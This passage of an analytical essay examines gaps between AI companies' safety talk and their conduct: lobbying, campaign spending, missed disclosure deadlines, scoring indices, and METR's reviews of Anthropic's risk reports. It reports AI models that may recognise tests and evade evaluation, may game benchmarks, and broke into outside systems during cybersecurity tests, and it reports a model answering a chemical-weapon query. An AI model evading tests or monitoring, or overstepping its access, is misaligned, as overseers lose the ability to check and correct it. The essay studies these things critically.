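These steps are in the same direction as the talk, which counts against reading the essay as organized hypocrisy. How strongly it does so depends on how much Anthropic gives up by taking them. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead measured the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The group's model gave a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

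In the same model, the waiting period slowed progress more than the six-week halt. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports most of the five elements but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the halt, Anthropic's most widely reported sacrifice, does the least to slow progress. The halt is easy to explain in a headline, and it could still allow useful security work, which was its stated purpose.

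### What Anthropic asked for in private

An organization can say quite different things to voters and to lawmakers, and outsiders rarely see both. They did in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a bill already under discussion. It would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

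Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft translated the company's existing policy proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request. He said it did not include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to be fully worked out as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for. He thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one in September.

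The dispute resumed after the November essay. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied at length on X, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered his reply in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have made the draft look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He also said that he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

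Brunsson's theory fits this part of the case best. One subunit addressed a small, closed audience while the chief executive addressed the public, and the two took different positions on the power of the states. Neither had to be insincere. Amodei had publicly opposed preemption in 2025, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind. However, an ordinary coordination failure would look the same from outside, and Anthropic started to correct the draft once people objected.

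Anthropic's other lobbying was also consistent with its talk. By Amodei's account, the company pushed for laws stronger than California's SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and was important in passing the Illinois law. He says he also worked on SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, because he believed the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral. He wrote several possible redesigns, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway. A company's amendments can rescue a bill or weaken it, and Amodei is not a neutral judge of which these did. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives some support to his claim about Massachusetts. It reports that a proposal there would make large developers hire independent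 evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risk, and that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with its largest competitors.

Safety advocates complain that Anthropic does less than it says, but some critics object even when its actions match its words. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, asks who would gain most from the rules Amodei proposes. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. One angry reply to Amodei on X accused him of using safety law to control who may develop AI. If these critics are right, Anthropic is seeking rules that suit itself. That would be regulatory capture and a good reason to distrust the proposals, but it would not be organized hypocrisy, because Anthropic's talk and lobbying would serve the same end.

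### Where the campaign money went

Campaign spending is a second comparison. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes money from both sides of a fight within the industry, so not all of it counts as opposition to regulation.

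Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules, started months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

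Anthropic's spending therefore matches its talk. OpenAI's talk and actions are harder to reconcile. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but OpenAI is on the opposite side from Anthropic on the Massachusetts proposal, which would make independent evaluation compulsory.

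That combination looks much more like Brunsson's city. A voluntary promise of access could reduce demand for a law requiring it, which is how talk replaces action in his theory. But there are other explanations. The super PAC money that Sledge traced came from OpenAI's president and investors, not from the company, and it began a year before Altman endorsed a slowdown. A company can also sincerely want evaluators, or a slower pace under federal law, and still think a particular state's bill is badly designed. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need to know what OpenAI asked Massachusetts lawmakers to change. A request to drop compulsory evaluation would suggest that the promise was substituting for the law, while a request for a different kind of evaluator would be compatible with Altman's promise.

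The spending also shows a limit to organized hypocrisy that Brunsson's city did not reach. Talk can make up for contrary action only while the audience does not hold the action against the organization. By late October, as the public turned against the industry, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost. Voters had many reasons for their choices, so these results don't show that the spending caused the defeats. But the networks' retreat from close races suggests that their support had become a liability.

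### Can talk bind a company later?

The main objection to Brunsson's view is that he treats talk as a substitute for action, when talk can also lead to action. The communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made this argument about corporate social responsibility in 2013. They used the term "aspirational talk" for statements of ideals that a company does not yet meet. Such statements give staff an ideal to work towards and outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Managers may also come to believe what they say. If critics attacked every difference between talk and practice, companies would learn to state only the ideals they already met, and would have less reason to improve.

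People have applied a related defense, called reformative hypocrisy, to AI. It holds that proclaiming a standard while falling short of it can be better than lowering the standard to match one's conduct, provided the speaker uses the standard to reform. Anthropic chose to lower the standard when it dropped its pause commitment, and someone who accepts this defense would worry that the more honest policy leaves critics with less to demand.

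Events at Anthropic give the objection some support, because each statement the company made gave critics firmer grounds for their next challenge. Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of November it had begun working with them. Advocates objected to the leaked draft partly because it fell short of what Anthropic had led them to expect, and the company agreed to change it. When Bullock questioned the company's sincerity, Amodei promised more specifically that Anthropic would support all five elements of his essay, with federal law mainly a floor, according to the translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

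A follower of Brunsson would say instead that Anthropic answered each build-up of criticism with a new commitment, and that a commitment to support future laws requires no action until there is a bill. On this view, Anthropic could keep responding this way indefinitely. The best evidence against this view is the promise about evaluators, which Anthropic acted on within about two months.

The two views lead to different predictions about what happens after an audience hears the talk. If talk is aspirational, critics should keep quoting it, pressure on the company should hold steady or rise, and the company should then take action that requires sacrifice. If talk is organized hypocrisy, critics should relax and the company should scale back or delay that action. So far Anthropic's critics have not relaxed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed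 with Amodei about preemption and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause, but still argued that the best Anthropic aims for is woefully inadequate. Investors and legislators may be easier to satisfy than these critics.

The most useful evidence would come from a bill that has a real chance of passing and would be expensive for Anthropic, such as one requiring a 90-day wait before its best model can help build the next one. Amodei has said publicly what the company will support. If the amendments Anthropic sends to legislators keep the wait and leave states free to go further, the essay will have constrained the company. If Anthropic praises the bill publicly while its amendments shorten the wait or bring back broad preemption of state law, and legislators accept the changes because of its reputation for caution, Brunsson will have described the company correctly.

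## How to measure the gap from published evidence

Before deciding whether either theory fits an AI company, an observer needs a record of what the company promised and what it then did. Assessing each promise separately is better than judging the safety policy as a whole, because a company may have kept some promises, broken others and not yet faced the situations that the rest cover.

### Coding a commitment

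A complete commitment has six parts: a trigger, a required action, someone who decides, a deadline, a means of checking and any exit. The table shows these parts for the restaurant's rule about unrefrigerated chicken and for one of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul. The Seoul wording comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents.

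| Part | Chicken rule | Seoul commitment IV |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chicken has been out of the refrigerator for four hours | Safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below the company's thresholds |
| Required action | Throw it out | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| Decider | The cook on duty | The company, which makes its own assessment |
| Deadline | Before anyone cooks it | None stated, though the action implies one |
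| Means of checking | The manager reads the temperature log | The company's public reporting, which may leave out sensitive details |
| Exit | None | The company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons |

The observer should leave any missing part blank and count the blank against the policy, but not against the company's conduct. If the policy gives no deadline, for example, it would be unfair to supply a reasonable one and then accuse the company of missing it.

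The observer then looks for evidence of conduct on each part and gives the commitment one of four marks:

- **Kept:** the trigger occurred, and the company did what it had promised on time.
- **Broken:** the trigger occurred, the company acted late or not at all, and no exit applied.
- **Untested:** the trigger has not occurred.
- **Unobservable:** outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger occurred or what the company did.

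It is easy to mistake an unobservable commitment for an untested one. Under commitment IV, the company assesses the risks and decides whether they exceed its thresholds. If it reports that no model's risks have exceeded them, the commitment is untested only if someone outside the company can confirm the report.

Evidence also varies in strength. A public release has a date that anyone can check. An admission that embarrasses the company deserves more weight than a general assurance that it meets its commitments. Observers should save copies of documents, because companies change them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that xAI's safety document for Grok 4 at first described testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change or updating the document's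 date.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, advertising that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no safety results with the model. Reporting by TIME and a timeline from a campaign group, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, give the later events:

- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the company had already run safety tests. She said it had not published a model card, a document that normally includes test results, because this was an "experimental" release.
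- On 9 April, Google did not answer a magazine's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved in testing.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers.
- On 28 April, it added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers, but did not name them.
- In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them. It named three outside testers and said that it had also shared the model with the UK institute, but only after the release.

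Three of the Seoul commitments apply.

| Commitment | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it | Google says it ran tests before the release, but published no results until afterwards | Unobservable |
| Publicly report capabilities and limitations | Google published a model card after 22 days, and the commitment has no deadline | Kept on a literal reading, broken if the report was due at release |
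| Explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess risks | Google did not answer in April and named testers about five months after the release | Broken |

The second mark depends on when the duty to report begins. Doshi said that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the model went into production. But days earlier, Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Without such a definition, a company can postpone reporting by calling a release experimental.

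OpenAI also relied on a definition when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument fits the Seoul text better than Google's, because the text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and has no exception for experimental releases.

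The third mark is also open to dispute, since the commitment to explain outside involvement has no deadline either. But Google did not answer when asked directly in April. The exception for sensitive information does not apply, because it covers commitments I to VI and this is commitment VIII. Google could have complied with one sentence, even one saying that no government had tested the model. There is a weaker case for complaining that Google gave the UK institute access only after the release, because signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

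When the mark depends on how someone reads the commitment, the observer should record both readings. For public reporting, much of the problem comes from the wording that Google and the other companies signed. OpenAI also delayed, publishing its safety report for Deep Research 22 days after it released the tool in February 2025. These delays do not show that either company tested its models badly.

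### xAI's missed deadline

The frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That day xAI (2025) published a draft. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and most of its thresholds were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The company had met the deadline for publishing a document but had not set the thresholds it had also promised. In a press release that month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

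In the draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. This is much easier to code than Google's commitments because the trigger was the draft's publication, the required action was to publish a new version, the deadline was 10 May, and anyone could check. The only possible loophole is the word "plan". *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that xAI let the date pass without acknowledging it on its official channels. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). The commitment is coded as broken because the final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

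xAI does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. AI Lab Watch reported that the company had only a few safety staff, which may be part of the reason, but a shortage of staff is itself a result of how a company spends its money.

xAI weakened its framework between the draft and the final version, which a record of the document's late arrival alone would not show. In the draft, xAI said that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, and that it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In the final version, it "may" do each of these things. xAI also dropped the draft's example thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. If xAI now left such a system running, it would not be breaking its own framework. Weakening the policy on these points makes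 a future gap between policy and practice less likely but doesn't make anyone safer.

Other parts of xAI's framework became firmer. The final version covers current models and sets two thresholds for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected that 50% is far too high and that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If that is right, xAI could meet the MASK threshold every time and gain little safety from it.

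Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that did not come from the company, as they did for xAI's threshold on restricted questions. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries. The week after the framework came out, AI Lab Watch asked the model directly how to make a chemical weapon, and it complied. A later attempt failed, apparently because xAI had added a filter. Outsiders still cannot tell whether xAI meets its commitment, because one answer cannot establish a rate above the threshold of one in 20, and xAI measures the rate on an internal set of questions. But the result is a good reason to doubt the company's figure.

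### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Coding takes time, so researchers who want to compare many companies usually score them against a checklist. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed these commitments, mostly in 2023. The eight commitments covered testing, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI for social problems.

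The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 scores across the companies. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were insufficient or the researchers found none. They did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team then settled the rest.

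OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The published abstract gives an average of 52%. Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, and the individual company scores average 52.5%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The body of Wang and colleagues' paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Three companies earned two of the three available points, 11 earned none, and no company earned all three, so the average could not have been higher than about 21%.

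A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, that disclosing security measures in full could weaken them, and that some signatories hardly develop models at all. In the terms used above, most of these zeros are unobservable and a few are untested. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public could not check the promises, but much weaker evidence that companies broke them.

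### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports, research papers, safety benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports which companies answered the survey.

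| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that did not answer had the four lowest scores. They may have had less safety work to report, or they may have scored lower because the reviewers knew less about them. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that answering does not raise a score much by itself.

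Two of the index's findings bear directly on the gap. The first is the weakening of pause pledges described earlier, which in some cases made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies, but the comparison only shows a change in formal structure, not whether the companies would have kept the original pledges.

The other finding, reported by the Future of Life Institute, is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety in ways that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This is closer to what Brunsson described, because it compares talk with action. It also depends more on judgment, since reviewers must decide what a reassuring statement implies about a product launch or a bill.

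The panel's own views may also affect the grades. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The panel may therefore grade every company harshly without changing the ranking. But Mistral argues that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers add safety controls themselves. If Mistral is right, the ranking is affected too.

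### Why a high score may not mean safer practice

Both projects rely heavily on what companies disclose. Ten of the index's 37 indicators cover information sharing, and many of the others are hard to assess without company documents. Most of those documents are part of a company's formal structure. A scorer who treats them as evidence of conduct compares the formal structure with itself and will find no gap even when the gap is large.

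Suppose a scorer looks for ten safety practices and gives a company one point for each practice it describes in public. Company A carries out four and describes all four, then publishes policies on four more that its staff ignore. Company B carries out seven but describes only two.

| Company | Carries out | Describes in public | Disclosure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the new policies | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
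| A, after the new policies | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| B | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Company A has doubled its score without changing what its staff do. It now scores four times as high as Company B, which does nearly twice as much safety work.

Something similar could happen with real companies. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. A lenient scorer might give xAI a point for that claim, but AI Lab Watch found it implausible and unsupported, and noted that Elon Musk said the following week that an engineer had taken the company's entire code base. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies a point for having an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a government-backed consortium, though the researchers did not assume that the companies shared any information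 about risks there. They also gave Meta a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They knew about this conflict but had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something contradictory.

Disclosure scores still have value despite this error. When a company has promised to report something, publishing the report is the conduct that matters, and seven of the 30 White House indicators are of this kind. Disclosure also makes later checks possible. Observers could catch xAI missing its deadline only because xAI had published one. The index is also meant to put pressure on companies' reputations, which might improve their practice. But writing a policy usually takes less work than carrying it out, so a company under this pressure may well start with the writing.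 If its score rises, an observer should check which indicators improved, then look for evidence from outside the company that its work changed too.

### Why untested commitments do not count as kept

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company would halt a dangerous model as its policy requires. Until a model triggers the rule, the company will have a clean record whether or not it would halt, so another year without a violation gives the observer no reason to change the estimate. If a model does trigger the rule and the company halts at great expense, the observer should raise the estimate sharply.

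Counting untested commitments as kept can make a poor record look good. Suppose a company has kept two of its ten commitments and broken one, while one is unobservable and six are untested. Counting the untested ones as kept gives a score of 80%, but only three commitments could be judged, and the company kept two of them. The observer should report all four totals, since a single percentage would hide how little evidence there is.

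In Wang and colleagues' results, labeling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92%. Many companies earned these points only because they did not make models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The difference is modest because most of those eight did well, but it would be much larger for a commitment that companies find hard to keep.

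The promises that are hardest to keep are likely to stay untested longest, and companies can withdraw them in the meantime. A scorer who counted an untested pause pledge as kept would have given the company full credit until the day it weakened the pledge. Until such a promise is tested, the only evidence may come from easier ones. Keeping those shows little, but a company that misses its own deadline for a document without explanation gives outsiders some reason to doubt its harder promises.

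## How to tell an ignored policy from one that is followed and fails

A company can keep every promise in its safety policy and still do little to make its models safe. Suppose a restaurant's cook follows its food safety rules by checking the refrigerator every hour, writing down the true reading and throwing out chicken on time. If the thermometer hangs in the coldest corner, the log will look fine while the chicken near the door spoils. Diners will get sick even though an inspector would correctly find that the cook followed the rules.

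In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan had described, people do not carry out the policy, as when a cook fills in the log without looking at the thermometer. In what Bromley and Powell called means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy but it does little to achieve its aim. They argued that researchers had concentrated on ignored policies while ineffective ones had become more common and more consequential.

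Critics need to know which kind they are facing. Surprise inspections may stop a cook from inventing readings, but they won't move the thermometer.

### Why accountability can produce ineffective policies

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to grow because outsiders increasingly demand accountability and transparency. Organizations now face pressure to follow their policies in a growing range of areas, from protecting nature to maintaining employee morale. This pressure makes ignoring a policy riskier without making the policy work. Where nobody can easily tell whether an activity serves its goal, organizations monitor and evaluate the activity. Bromley and Powell expected three consequences: more complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources diverted from the organization's main goals.

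Complexity and constant reform are easy to find at AI developers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic describes a review process for models it is about to use internally, includes a review of the risk assessment written by its own model, Claude, and lists recent changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But a company learning to manage an unfamiliar risk would also add procedures and revise them. Diverted resources would be stronger evidence of a problem, but an observer could identify them only by knowing what the safety staff would otherwise have done with their time.

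Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that efforts to make companies follow a voluntary sustainability standard, such as the labels on fish and timber, can make the standard less likely to achieve its goal. He called a field opaque when observers struggle to see what organizations do, to connect it to results and to measure those results. In such a field, a company can adopt a standard for the label and skip the work. The people who run the standard respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and "best practices" for everyone to copy.

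These measures improve compliance. But the field is opaque partly because causes interact and conditions differ from place to place. A rigid rule suits only some of those conditions and leaves companies little room to use their own judgment. Rules loose enough to allow that judgment are also easier to evade.

Wijen's paper is conceptual. Some of the studies he cites found that sustainability standards led to improvements, while others found little or no effect, or a negative one. The trade-off he describes could produce these mixed results, but so could differences in quality between standards.

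AI safety testing is opaque in all three of Wijen's senses. Suppose a regulator required every developer to run the same 500 questions on each model and publish the score. Anyone could check compliance, and a disclosure score would reward it. But a developer could train its models on similar questions, and a model might be dangerous in a way that none of the 500 covered. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game existing alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

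The regulator could instead ask each developer to look for whatever dangers seem most likely in its own model. This would let a careful developer do better than the fixed test, but it would also let a careless one do almost nothing. Phrases such as "as appropriate" in safety frameworks are therefore loopholes, but removing them would also remove room for judgment.

Wijen thought the trade-off could be reduced but not eliminated. He recommended designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and developing "niche" standards for particular conditions. In AI, a niche standard might cover only agents that work inside the developer's own systems. Greater disclosure could also make the trade-off less severe, because part of the opacity in AI comes from developers' choices about what to publish.

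### Is an ineffective policy really decoupled?

In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) objected to using the word "decoupling" both for ignoring a policy and for following one that fails. They argued that ignoring a policy can help an organization stay legitimate, whereas an ineffective policy is a technical problem that calls for better design.

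They also thought the two ideas rest on incompatible theories. Means–ends decoupling requires a fixed goal against which to judge the means. But in the tradition behind Meyer and Rowan's work, people create and revise goals, often to suit the means they already have. For example, an AI developer could define a dangerous ability as whatever its existing tests measure, which would make any model that passed safe by definition.

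They also objected that Wijen's trade-off is static. Like the defenders of aspirational talk, they argued that public promises can leave a company "morally entrapped", so that a policy adopted for show becomes the first step toward an effective one.

The distinction is still useful despite Haack and Schoeneborn's point about the word, but that point limits what an ineffective test can show about Meyer and Rowan's theory. If a developer uses a weak test because nobody has built a better one, inexperience is enough to explain the gap. The theory adds more to the explanation if the developer learns that the test is weak and keeps relying on it because outsiders accept the result.

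### What a passed test shows

A policy that requires safety tests can fail even if staff run every test honestly. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer's test catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test catches 50 of the dangerous models and misses the other 50. It flags 45 of the safe models and passes 855. In total 905 models pass, of which 50 are dangerous:

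P(dangerous given a pass) = 50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%

Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5.5%, so a developer can follow its policy and still release a dangerous model. A flag is much more informative, since 50 of the 95 flagged models are dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches. Throughout the table, the test flags 5% of safe models.

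| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10% |

At 5% sensitivity, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a model is safe. The paperwork would look the same in all four rows.

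More testing does not always help. If a second test catches half of dangerous models and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, a model that passes both has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models pass because they recognize when they are being tested, the same ones may pass both tests, in which case the second pass adds no evidence of safety.

Developers can estimate how sensitive their tests are by planting known faults and counting how many the tests find, although hidden faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains a small check of this kind. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed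 some transcripts in which models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

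METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic doubts that its models have strong covert capabilities. It also claims, based partly on its alignment assessment and on experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The safeguards include monitoring, mostly by automated review of what models have done inside the company, and restrictions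 that block some actions in advance.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

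METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, so its view of the monitoring comes from Anthropic's account rather than an inspection. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented and kept its conclusions.

### Which findings show which kind of gap

METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are evidence of means–ends decoupling. Anthropic kept its promise to assess its models and report on the risk, but its assessment might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, as in the lower rows of the table.

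METR had raised similar concerns before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model may have reduced by recognizing that it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research and development was very low, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The miscounted answer was a mistake in carrying out the method, while the other problems were in its design.

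METR also accepted the conclusion in May because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. In both May and October, the risk assessment failed to show outsiders that the risk was low, though there is no sign that a catastrophe resulted. This weakness will become more serious as models improve, because their limited abilities will no longer make up for weak safeguards.

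METR's finding about monitoring is harder to classify. The monitors may have covered less of Anthropic's work than the company had stated, in which case its practice was weaker than its policy, or they may have covered everything but missed bad behavior, in which case the monitoring itself failed. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the examples that Anthropic withheld. Either way, the public version gave too favorable an impression.

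Other disclosures in the Risk Report are easier to classify. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance in which unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the gap made its past assessment of that risk look too favorable. In both cases the safeguard was absent, so practice fell short of what a reader would expect from the policy. Neither case shows that anyone ignored the policy on purpose, and Anthropic disclosed both.

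A flaw in a policy can also cause staff to break it without knowing. If a weak test doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold, they may miss a step that the policy requires because they believe it is not yet due. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR got much more access to the company, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were no longer informative because models scored near the top.

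### How Anthropic responded

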